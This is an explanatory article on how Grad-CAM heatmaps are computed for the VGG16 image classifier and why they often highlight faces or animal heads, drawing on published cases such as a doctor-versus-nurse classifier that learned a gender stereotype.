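# Grad-CAM heatmaps and why they highlight faces in VGG16 image classifiers

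## VGG16 and what a heatmap is meant to show

Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining an image classifier's output. For one class at a time, it produces a heatmap, a coarse overlay on the photograph that marks the regions said to support that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) and tested much of it on VGG16, a 2014 neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. When they retrained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses, the heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, although a uniform or a stethoscope would also have been evidence.

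To judge whether a heatmap that highlights a face shows that the classifier relies on the face, we need to know how VGG16 gets from pixels to a class and what the heatmap's colours measure.

### From pixels to class scores

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built a family of networks to test how much extra depth would improve accuracy. The networks are called VGG after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where they were built. VGG16 is the version with 16 layers of learned weights. It was trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition competition.

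The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. Thirteen convolutional layers process it first. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood by its weights, and their sum becomes one cell of a new grid, called a channel or feature map. The weights are the same at every position, so the grid records where in the image one kind of pattern occurs, and how strongly. The first layer has 64 filters, so it has 64 channels. In later layers, each filter spans all the channels of the previous layer, so a filter in the last convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights.

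Each convolution is followed by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. After each of the five blocks of convolutions, a max-pooling step halves the height and width of the grids by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 group of cells.

The table shows an image's path up to the last pooling step. Its last two columns give the spacings and windows that Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*.

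| Stage | Convolutional layers | Channels | Grid | Spacing of cells (pixels) | Window of one cell at the end of the stage (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 |
| Block 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 |
| Block 5 (ends with conv5_3) | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 |
| Last pooling step | none | 512 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 |

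Grad-CAM normally builds its VGG16 heatmaps from conv5_3, the third convolutional layer of the fifth block. Channels at this depth respond to recognisable things. When Yu and colleagues arranged image patches by their conv5_3 activations, cars, insects and dog faces each clustered together. The most active channels for the car patches responded to windows, bonnets and wheels.

After conv5_3 the last pooling step leaves 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers, and three fully connected layers turn these into an output. In a fully connected layer every unit takes in every number from the layer before, each with a weight of its own. The first two have 4,096 units each. The last has 1,000, one per ImageNet class, and what comes out of it are the class scores, which many authors call logits. A class score can be any number, negative ones included. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores S into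 probabilities that add up to one:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Grad-CAM works from the score for one class, before the softmax converts the scores of all the classes into probabilities. The distinction matters because a class's probability can change even when its score does not. Suppose there are only two classes, "nurse" with a score of 5 and "doctor" with a score of 3. The softmax gives "nurse" a probability of 88 percent. If the "doctor" score drops to 1, the probability of "nurse" rises to 98 percent, though the evidence for "nurse" has not changed.

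### How much of the image one cell covers

Each cell of conv5_3 has a receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect its value, of up to 196 × 196 pixels. (Near the border, part of this window falls outside the picture, where the network has only zeros.) The receptive field is much larger than the area a cell appears to cover when the heatmap is stretched over the image. Neighbouring cells stand for points 16 pixels apart, and 14 × 16 = 224, so each cell looks like a 16 × 16 tile of the photograph, roughly 150 times smaller in area than the full window. A hot cell over somebody's face could therefore in principle owe its value to a collar or to a hand holding a syringe.

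In practice, pixels in the middle of the window affect a unit far more than those at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each input pixel's influence on a unit by the derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel. Central pixels have more influence because they reach the unit along many paths through the layers, while outer pixels have very few. For simplified networks, they proved that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. They also proved that with n stacked layers the influential region grows only as √n, while the full window grows in proportion to n. In simulations with random weights, the growth exponent was 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

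*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion for a trained network, an older one with 163-pixel windows in its last convolutional layer. The experiment replaced small patches of an image with other patches that had the most similar features, and the replacements matched the originals in colour specifically at the centres of the windows.

The tile reading is therefore defensible as an approximation, but these results do not show how accurate it is for VGG16. This is because Luo and colleagues took their trained examples from a different type of network, and because they found that pooling-like steps widen the influential region, and VGG16 has five such steps. The 196 pixels are best taken as an upper limit.

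### One weight per position, or one per channel

At test time, Simonyan and Zisserman rewrote the first fully connected layer as a convolution with 7 × 7 filters, the same size as the grid it receives. Each of the layer's 4,096 units has 49 weights for every channel, one for each position. The same pattern is therefore multiplied by separate weights in the top and bottom rows, and training can give those weights different values or even opposite signs. The layer has 25,088 × 4,096 weights, about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters.

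Many other networks do without this. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, proposed global average pooling, which replaces each channel by the average of its cells. If F_k is the average of channel k, a classifier with one layer on top of the averages computes

S_c = Σ_k w_k · F_k

with a single weight w_k for each channel and class (leaving out a constant). Where in the image the pattern occurred no longer makes a difference. Lin and colleagues wanted mainly to curb overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training images too closely. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, their network had a test error of 10.41 percent with global average pooling and 11.59 percent with a fully connected layer in its place; dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, brought the latter down to 10.88. *Multilevel neural networks with dual-stage feature fusion for human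 activity recognition* (2026) still gives fewer parameters and less overfitting as the grounds for using it.

Having one weight per channel is useful for heatmaps because the weight shows how important that channel is for a class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used such weights to build Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. VGG16 does not have one weight per channel, so they removed everything above conv5_3, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained the network. Its first guess was then wrong for 33.4 percent of ImageNet validation images, up from 31.2 percent. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged and computes one weight per channel from gradients instead.

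This is one reason VGG16 remains a useful test bed. More accurate networks existed by 2016, when Selvaraju and colleagues described much deeper residual networks as the state of the art. But VGG16 has the fully connected layers that Grad-CAM was designed to handle, and its layers form a single chain without branches, so a researcher can follow a signal through it by hand. Its last convolutional grid is 14 × 14, finer than the 7 × 7 grid of GoogLeNet, which came out the same year. Simonyan and Zisserman released the trained weights, and anyone can adapt them to a new task by replacing the final layer. *Image Classification for CSSVD Detection in Cacao Plants* (2024) does this with three outputs instead of 1,000. Most of the original Grad-CAM results also come from VGG16, so later critics can test them on the same network. The drawback is that faults caused by the fully connected layers may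 not appear in networks with global average pooling.

### The tools that came before

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with several older methods for finding which pixels matter, two of which use gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a number in the network is the rate at which the score changes when only that number changes slightly. If the gradient is 2, raising the number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes these gradients for all pixels in one backward pass.

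In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made a map directly from the gradients of the class score with respect to the pixels. They reasoned that although the score is a complicated function of the image, a weighted sum of the pixels approximates it well very close to a given image, and the weights are the gradients. Each pixel of the map gets the largest absolute gradient among its three colours, so a bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot, in either direction. This measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, which is not quite the same as the pixel's contribution to the score. They also warned that such a map might catch only the most discriminative part of an object, the part that best separates its class from the others, so they used colour segmentation to spread the highlighted area over the rest of the object. The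 same effect could explain why a map highlights a face but not the body.

Input gradients tend to look noisy. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which gives much cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation sets the signal to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets it to zero wherever the backward signal is negative, which removes everything that would have lowered the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. The maps can also fail to distinguish classes. Selvaraju and colleagues made guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" from one photograph of both animals, and the two maps were nearly identical.

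The occlusion test uses no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded, for each position, the probability that their eight-layer network gave to the correct class. (The test also works with the class score.) In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In another picture, of a dog with people, the channel with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer responded to the people's faces, but it was covering the dog that lowered the probability of the correct class. A channel can therefore respond strongly to a face even when the class score depends on something else, because the classifier combines many channels. The occlusion test is slower than Grad-CAM because each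 position of the square needs its own run through the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

### Three readings of one map

People use heatmaps to locate an object, to show what the network used, or to highlight the evidence a person would find reasonable, often without saying which. The same map can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a classifier might identify nurses by their hairstyle. Given a photograph of a nurse in uniform, a map meant to locate the nurse should cover the whole person, a map of what the network used should cover the hair and little else, and a map of the evidence a person would find reasonable should cover the uniform.

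Localisation, or finding the object, is easy to score because annotators have drawn boxes around the objects in ImageNet images. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest hot region of each map and compared it with the annotators' box. On VGG16, Grad-CAM's first-guess localisation error was 56.51 percent, against 61.12 percent for input gradients and 57.20 percent for CAM on the rebuilt network. But good localisation does not show that the object decided the output. Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that VGG16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still highlighted the right animals. They counted this as robustness, which is fair for localisation. But the maps do not show why the network chose "airliner", because a map for one class concerns only that class's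 score, whether or not it is the highest.

A heatmap is plausible if it looks right to a person. In one study, 54 online workers saw maps from VGG16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favoured VGG16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation, and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. The preference was real, but the workers could not check whether either map was true to its network. A map's appearance can also be misleading. In a separate study, people correctly named the class in 44.44 percent of cases with guided backpropagation and 53.33 percent with deconvolution, an older technique whose pictures Selvaraju and colleagues found less pleasing.

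A map is faithful if it shows what the network's output depends on, whether or not that dependence is sensible. Faithfulness is the property needed to tell whether a classifier relies on faces, and it is the hardest to verify because nobody can mark the correct regions on the photograph in advance. Selvaraju and colleagues used the occlusion test as their reference and measured how well each method's ranking of image regions agreed with it, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM scored 0.254, CAM 0.208 and guided backpropagation 0.168. These results support the researchers' claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the two older methods. However, 0.254 is still weak agreement, so a Grad-CAM map could still highlight a face when covering that face would hardly change the classifier's score.

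## How Grad-CAM computes its map

Grad-CAM is easiest to understand through its forerunner, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), because the value of each cell in a CAM map is proportional to that cell's share of the class score. Grad-CAM builds a map of the same form but computes its channel weights differently.

### Class Activation Mapping

In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer on top, the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages, with a weight w_k for each channel. Let A_k(i,j) be the activation of channel k in the cell at row i and column j, and let Z be the number of cells in the grid. Written out in full, the score is

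S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i,j)

Averaging over the grid and adding up the channels are both sums, so their order makes no difference. We can just as well add up the channels within each cell first and average over the grid afterwards:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i,j)

If the CAM map M is 5 in one cell and −1 in another, the first cell raises the class score by 5/Z and the second lowers it by 1/Z, where Z is the number of cells. These contributions add up to the whole score because Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's constant term to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy. Each class has its own weights, so one photograph gives a different map for each class. In a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

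Rebuilding and retraining VGG16 for CAM lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. AlexNet lost more when Zhou and colleagues rebuilt it in the same way. Its first-guess error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9 percent.

Another drawback, besides the loss of accuracy, is that the CAM map comes from the convolutional layer that the researchers added, which has 1,024 channels and no counterpart in the original VGG16. Retraining may also have changed what the older layers respond to. A CAM map that highlights a nurse's face is therefore evidence about the rebuilt network, and only indirectly about VGG16.

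The rebuilt network may also respond to more of the object. Zhou and colleagues argued that average pooling encourages this during training, because every cell with a low activation lowers the channel's average. If the network kept only each channel's largest activation, one discriminative part would be enough to produce a high value. They trained a version of GoogLeNet with each method. Both classified about equally well, but the one with average pooling located objects slightly better, with an error of 56.40 percent against 57.78. The original VGG16 does not average its channels, so the argument does not apply to it.

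### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM first runs a forward pass of the photograph through the unmodified VGG16 and stores the activations of conv5_3 after the ReLU. There are 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations, and none is negative.

The user then picks a class, usually the network's first guess, though any class will do. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) gives code for the method in Keras, a neural network library, and tries it on a photograph of a dog and a cat. Xception, a later network than VGG16, gave "chow" a score of 4.6 and "Egyptian cat" 4.4, and the code produces a map for either.

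Next, Selvaraju and colleagues run a backward pass. They set the gradient to 1 for the chosen class score and 0 for all the others, then backpropagate through the fully connected layers and the last pooling step to conv5_3. This gives every activation in conv5_3 a gradient. In VGG16, most of these gradients are zero because the pooling step discards three of every four activations, and slightly changing a discarded activation doesn't affect the score.

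Starting from the score instead of the probability changes what the map shows. For a classifier with only two classes, "nurse" and "doctor", the gradient of the probability is

∂P(nurse)/∂A = P(nurse) · P(doctor) · (∂S_nurse/∂A − ∂S_doctor/∂A)

A map made from this gradient would show what separates nurses from doctors, while a map made from the score shows what raises the "nurse" score, whether or not it also raises the "doctor" score. A face that raises both scores equally does not help decide between the two classes, yet it can be highlighted in both Grad-CAM maps. Many ready-made networks have the softmax built into their last layer, so a programmer has to remove it before computing the map, as fchollet does in one line of code.

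The third step turns the gradients into channel weights. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z = 196 cells:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j)

Selvaraju and colleagues call this weight a partial linearisation of the network above conv5_3. If we freeze every ReLU and pooling choice as this photograph set it, the calculation from conv5_3 to the class score consists only of multiplications and additions, and the gradients are its coefficients. Each channel has 196 coefficients, one per cell, and Grad-CAM replaces them with their average, which discards any differences between positions.

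A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern would, on average, raise the score, and a negative weight means that it would lower it. Selvaraju and colleagues used a separate method to name the channels of a VGG16 trained to recognise places, then looked at the channels with the highest and lowest weights. For a photograph classified as a bookstore, the highest-weighted channels had names such as "book" and "shelf", while the lowest-weighted had names such as "sky", "road", "water" and "car". Even a large weight affects the map only where its channel is active, so the "sky" channel would have added little or nothing to this map because the picture contained no sky.

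In the fourth step, Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell and applies a ReLU to the sums:

L(i,j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j) )

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what supports the class. They expected negative cells to belong mostly to other classes in the picture.

To display the map, the program first divides it by its largest value, so the hottest cell is always 1, however weak the evidence in it. It then enlarges the 14 × 14 grid to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres by blending the nearest values. fchollet colours the map on a scale from blue to red and lays it over the photograph at 40 percent strength. The smooth outline of a hot region comes from the enlargement. The network produced only one number for every 16 × 16 pixels, so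 an outline that seems to follow a jaw or a hairline is no more precise than that.

### A worked example

A 2 × 2 grid with two channels is small enough to work through by hand. Channel 1 is active in the top row and channel 2 in the bottom row.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, activations | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel 1, gradients | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
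| Channel 2, activations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Channel 2, gradients | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| After the ReLU | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by the maximum | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of channel 1 is the average of its gradients, (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.3. The weight of channel 2 is −0.1. In the top left cell the weighted sum is 0.3 × 3 + (−0.1) × 0 = 0.9, and in the bottom right cell it is 0.3 × 0 + (−0.1) × 4 = −0.4.

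The finished map is blank in the bottom right, even though that corner has the strongest activation in the example, a 4. That activation comes from channel 2 and counts against the class, so the ReLU removes it. A reader who sees only the last row of the table cannot tell this corner from one where no channel responded.

### When Grad-CAM and CAM agree

Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM gives the CAM map, up to a constant factor and the ReLU, in any network that CAM can handle. Take a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, and raise one activation in channel k by a small amount δ. The average of the channel rises by δ/Z, so the class score rises by w_k · δ/Z. The gradient is therefore

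∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j) = w_k / Z

and it is the same in every cell of the channel. The average of Z equal numbers is that number, so α_k = w_k / Z. Putting this into the weighted sum gives

Σ_k α_k · A_k(i,j) = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k · A_k(i,j) = M(i,j) / Z

Every cell is the CAM value divided by Z, and the factor 1/Z cancels when the program divides by the maximum. (Zhou and colleagues define pooling as a sum over the cells instead of an average, so α_k equals w_k and there is no factor to cancel.) CAM still differs in keeping its negative cells. The published localisation errors fit the proof. Selvaraju and colleagues list 60.09 percent for both methods on GoogLeNet, which ends in global average pooling.

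The proof works only if all cells of a channel have the same gradient. In the worked example, this is true of channel 2 but not channel 1. A network with global average pooling could not produce channel 1's gradients, but VGG16 can, because its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position and its last pooling step sends gradients to only some of the cells.

As a result, a Grad-CAM map of VGG16 loses the property that made CAM easy to interpret, because a cell's value is no longer strictly its share of the class score. In the example, the weighted sums add up to 0.6, but multiplying every activation by its own gradient instead of the average gives a total of 1.0. A hot cell shows where channels with high average gradients are active, which may or may not be close to that cell's share of the score.

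### What happens when a step changes

Selvaraju and colleagues checked their design by changing one step at a time and measuring how well the resulting maps located objects in ImageNet photographs. The figures below come from a single crop of each image, so they are not comparable with the 56.51 percent error given earlier, which came from ten crops per image.

| Version | First-guess localisation error (percent) |
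|---|---|
| Grad-CAM as designed | 59.65 |
| No ReLU on the finished sum | 74.98 |
| Absolute value of every gradient | 58.19 |
| Largest gradient in each channel instead of the average | 59.96 |
| Backward pass as in guided backpropagation | 59.14 |
| Backward pass as in deconvolution | 83.95 |

Leaving out the ReLU raises the error by 15 points. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to negative values, which they take as a sign of confusion between several classes in one image. The way a program displays negative values could make the map worse. If it rescales the weighted sums in the worked example so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, the top right cell rises from 0.33 to 0.54. A cell with a sum of zero would get 0.31, so regions unrelated to the class would look warm.

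Absolute gradients score slightly better on the benchmark than the official version, but they explain the network's decision less well. In the worked example, they change the weight of channel 2 from −0.1 to 0.1, which makes the bottom right cell the second hottest in the map even though it counts against the class. This hardly lowers the benchmark score because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. If the only object in the picture is a dog, a map that mixes evidence for and against "dog" may still cover the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the signed gradients, which was the right decision for anyone who wants to know what the network relied on.

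Taking the largest gradient instead of the average makes almost no difference to the error. Selvaraju and colleagues preferred the average because a maximum is more sensitive to noise.

The last two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block negative signals in the backward pass, but deconvolution ignores whether the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded from deconvolution's poor maps that negative gradients carry important information about the class. The localisation errors do not support this well, since the guided version also discards negative signals and has a lower error than the original. The gap between 59.14 and 83.95 more likely comes from deconvolution ignoring which units were active in the forward pass. The pictures for their "tiger cat" example do give their view some support, because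 the guided version separated the classes less clearly than ordinary Grad-CAM.

### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the choice changes the map. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because they expected it to offer the best compromise between semantic content and spatial detail. Later convolutional layers respond to larger and more recognisable things, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers after them have no spatial grid from which to make a map.

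Selvaraju and colleagues compared "tiger cat" maps made from a series of layers in VGG16. They found that the best-looking maps often came from the deepest convolutional layer, and that maps from layers closer to the input located the cat less and less well. They attribute this to earlier layers having smaller receptive fields and responding to local features. A cell at the end of VGG16's third block covers at most 40 × 40 pixels. If a face in the photograph is 100 pixels wide, such a cell can cover an eye or part of a mouth, but not the whole face. A channel at that depth may respond to the same kind of edge on a face, a sleeve and a door frame, and Grad-CAM cannot separate them because it gives each channel only one weight.

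The evidence is weaker than the confident wording suggests, because it consists of pictures of a single class, judged by eye. However, Selvaraju and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 200-layer residual network. Maps from the last group of layers located both the cat and the dog, but maps from earlier groups, which have finer grids, did not. Residual networks with 18 and 50 layers behaved the same way. A user who moves to an earlier layer for a sharper picture of the face should therefore expect a less reliable map.

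Software can also change the layer without the user noticing. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the documentation for a PyTorch package, lists the last module of the convolutional part as a common choice for VGG networks. In PyTorch's standard VGG16, that module is the final pooling step, which comes after conv5_3. The resulting map has 7 × 7 cells instead of 14 × 14, and each cell stands for 32 × 32 pixels. With these larger cells, a hot region that would have fit inside a small face could also cover the collar.

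### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM can show that the network's evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but its 14 × 14 grid is too coarse to show whether that evidence lies in the stripes or the ears. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in both maps. In the result, called Guided Grad-CAM, the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes stand out, and the dog beside it disappears. Using deconvolution instead of guided backpropagation gave similar but noisier pictures.

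The fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM picture comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, so differences between classes come almost entirely from the coarse grid. If the picture for "nurse" shows sharply drawn eyes, the coarse map has placed the evidence somewhere around the face, and guided backpropagation supplies the fine detail there. The picture does not show that the eyes mattered more for "nurse" than the cheeks did, or that they mattered for "nurse" in particular.

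When Selvaraju and colleagues asked people to name the class from the picture, 61.23 percent of the answers were right with Guided Grad-CAM, about 17 points more than with guided backpropagation alone. The coarse map therefore adds substantial information about the class. The fine detail barely improves faithfulness, since agreement with the occlusion test was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, only 0.007 higher than for plain Grad-CAM.

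### Counterfactual maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that highlights what counts against a class. They reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging and leave the other steps unchanged:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij −∂S_c/∂A_k(i,j)

The Grad-CAM paper calls the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what the map highlights should make the network more confident in the class. The paper shows one such map for each animal in the photograph of the cat and the dog.

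Reversing the sign of the gradients reverses the sign of every weight and so of every cell in the weighted sum. The counterfactual map shows exactly the cells that the ReLU removes from the ordinary map, and it needs no new information from the network. In the worked example, the sums become −0.9, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and the finished map is 0 in the top row and 0.5 and 1 in the bottom row. Because the program scales each map by its own maximum, the bottom-right cell, originally −0.4, now looks as strong as the top-left cell, originally 0.9, did in the ordinary map.

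In a nurse classifier, a face that is blank in the ordinary "nurse" map may be irrelevant to the score or may lower it. The counterfactual map can distinguish these cases, but it uses the same averaged weights as the ordinary map, so an error in those weights will affect both maps. A direct check is to cover the face, run the network again, and see whether the "nurse" score rises.

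## Recorded cases of maps that land on faces, and some that do not

Few researchers have studied why heatmaps highlight faces. Most recorded cases are a few photographs in papers on other topics, and in some of them the face was a useful cue for the classification.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine. The network did well on validation images from the same search engine, but its accuracy was only 82 percent on a test set in which the proportion of men was the same among doctors and nurses.

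The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network also misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that it had learned a gender stereotype. It could have learned this from the search results, in which 78 percent of the doctor images showed men and 93 percent of the nurse images showed women. Labeling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 86 percent of such images.

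They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its test accuracy rose to 90 percent, and the highlighted regions moved. The paper's appendix shows this for three photographs. In one, both versions correctly identified a nurse, but the first version's map highlighted her face and the retrained version's highlighted her short sleeves. In the other two, the first version mistook a doctor for a nurse, and its maps highlighted the face and hairstyle. The retrained version got both right, and its maps highlighted a white coat and a stethoscope.

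Both versions had the same layers and the same 14 × 14 grid, and Selvaraju and colleagues used the same method to make the maps. Changing the training photographs was enough to move the maps, so the architecture of VGG16 cannot be the whole reason the first ones landed on faces.

It is less certain that the first version relied on the face itself. Selvaraju and colleagues ran occlusion tests on other photographs in the same paper, but they do not report covering the faces and measuring how much the scores changed. The remaining evidence is more about gender than faces. The mistakes suggest that gender affected the output, but a network can detect gender from hair, body shape or the cut of a uniform as well as from a face. Balancing the data would have made gender less useful no matter which part of the picture the network used to detect it.

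The 82 percent accuracy also limits how much the network can have depended on gender. Assuming the classes are equally large, a classifier that uses only gender gets half of its answers right when both contain the same proportion of men. The first version did much better, so it must have used other evidence as well, perhaps including the clothes that its published maps did not highlight. Three photographs are too few to establish how often its maps looked like the ones in the appendix.

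### Two people in a segmentation benchmark

The same paper contains a face-centred map for the class "person", from an experiment on segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a photograph to a class. Training a network for this usually requires photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects by hand. Kolesnikov and Lampert developed a method that needs only a list of the classes in each picture. The method takes a small region from a heatmap as a seed, expands it to a reasonable size, and fits the result to the object's boundaries.

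Kolesnikov and Lampert took their seeds from CAM maps. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps from VGG16 instead and tested the result on PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark of everyday photographs. The overall overlap between the segmentations and the annotators' outlines, as a share of their combined area, rose from 44.6 to 49.6 percent.

One of the failures Selvaraju and colleagues show involves a photograph of two people. The map missed their clothes, and the finished segmentation covered only their faces. The researchers wrote that this "could be because the most discriminative parts are their faces", but they did not test the idea.

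This case is harder to explain than that of the nurses. Gender explains why the first doctor-or-nurse network used the face, but gender does not help to tell a person from a bus or a cow, and clothes would do that nearly as well as a face. The coarse grid, which Selvaraju and colleagues blame for a map that missed some very thin bicycles, is also an unlikely cause, because clothes usually fill more cells than a face does. Faces may have been a more reliable cue than clothes, which vary far more from one photograph to the next. Another possibility is that the clothes raised the "person" score, but too weakly to pass the cut-off that turns a heatmap into a seed.

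### Animal heads

Maps that cover only an animal's head are a familiar problem in object localisation. *Cross-layer Attention Network for Fine-grained Visual Categorization* (Huang, Wang and Yang, 2022) has the clearest report of this for VGG16. Huang and colleagues trained VGG16 on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and found that Grad-CAM maps from conv5_3 "usually" highlighted the head. They give no count. Their photographs were 448 × 448 pixels, which produces a grid of 28 × 28 cells, so a head could be several cells wide.

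The VGG16 model behind the bird maps had global average pooling and one fully connected layer instead of the usual three. Its Grad-CAM maps are therefore equivalent to CAM maps, and a hot cell over a bird's head did contribute strongly to the class score, although the cell's receptive field extends beyond the head. This makes the bird maps better evidence of reliance on heads than the nurse maps are of reliance on faces.

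Species that look alike often differ in small details, so concentrating on one part may help a classifier tell them apart. But other parts were useful besides the head. When Huang and colleagues added modules that pass information between the later layers, the maps from different layers highlighted different parts of the object, and accuracy on the birds rose from 79.1 to 86.8 percent.

Other networks produce similar maps. *Hide-and-Seek* (2017) compares CAM maps from two AlexNets with global average pooling, one trained normally and the other trained on images with random patches hidden. In three rows of examples, the normally trained network's maps covered only the animals' faces, while the other network's maps also covered parts of the body. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018) also describes CAM as finding only a small part of a bird, such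 as the head.

*Region-CAM* (Cai, 2025) still describes conventional CAM methods as highlighting only the most discriminative regions of an object. On PASCAL VOC training images, the original CAM maps overlapped with the annotators' outlines by 46.51 percent, and Region-CAM's maps by 60.12 percent. These papers all propose a remedy, so their example pictures naturally show the problem at its worst. They show that maps can miss most of an animal, but not how often the highlighted part is the head. In one *Hide-and-Seek* example, the map missed a squirrel's tail.

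*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) provides a measurement for birds, though from a different kind of network. It examines models that predict describable features of a bird, such as wing colour. In the models it tests for this purpose, each feature's score depends on a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so the score can be traced exactly to that patch without a heatmap method that might distort the result.

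Some of these models learned from labels that were the same for every photograph of a species. They scored 0.80 for the head and 0.18 for the body, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how often the patch lay close to the right part of the bird. They predicted features of the body, wings and tail mostly from the head. That works because a model that recognises the species by its head can predict the colour of the tail without using the part of the image that shows it. Models trained on labels made separately for each photograph scored 0.59 for the head and 0.46 for the body.

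The preference for heads in these models cannot be an artefact of Grad-CAM, because nobody used Grad-CAM to find it. It also weakened when the labels changed, much as the highlighted regions in the doctor-or-nurse network moved when its training photographs changed.

### Maps that leave the face out

VGG16 can also recognise a person without using the face. To demonstrate CAM, one programmer froze the network's convolutional layers, added global average pooling and one new layer, and trained only the new layer to separate photographs of people from other photographs. The classifier classified about 95 percent of its validation images correctly. In one example it correctly labelled an image "person", but the map highlighted none of the face regions. The programmer found this disappointing and suggested training on more images with clear faces.

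The convolutional layers had not changed since their ImageNet training, so this classifier had the same channels as the original VGG16, including any that respond to faces. Its new layer evidently gave more weight to other channels, at least in this photograph. The size of the training images may explain why, since they were only 68 pixels wide and 128 high. If a standing person filled the height of the picture, the head would have been roughly 16 pixels high, which is one cell of the grid. The classifier could learn little from a face that small, while the outline of the body runs through many cells.

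Like the bird maps, this one was made with CAM, so each cell shows its share of the score. A single picture from a programming demonstration is enough to refute the idea that VGG16 always needs the face, but not to show what VGG16 normally uses.

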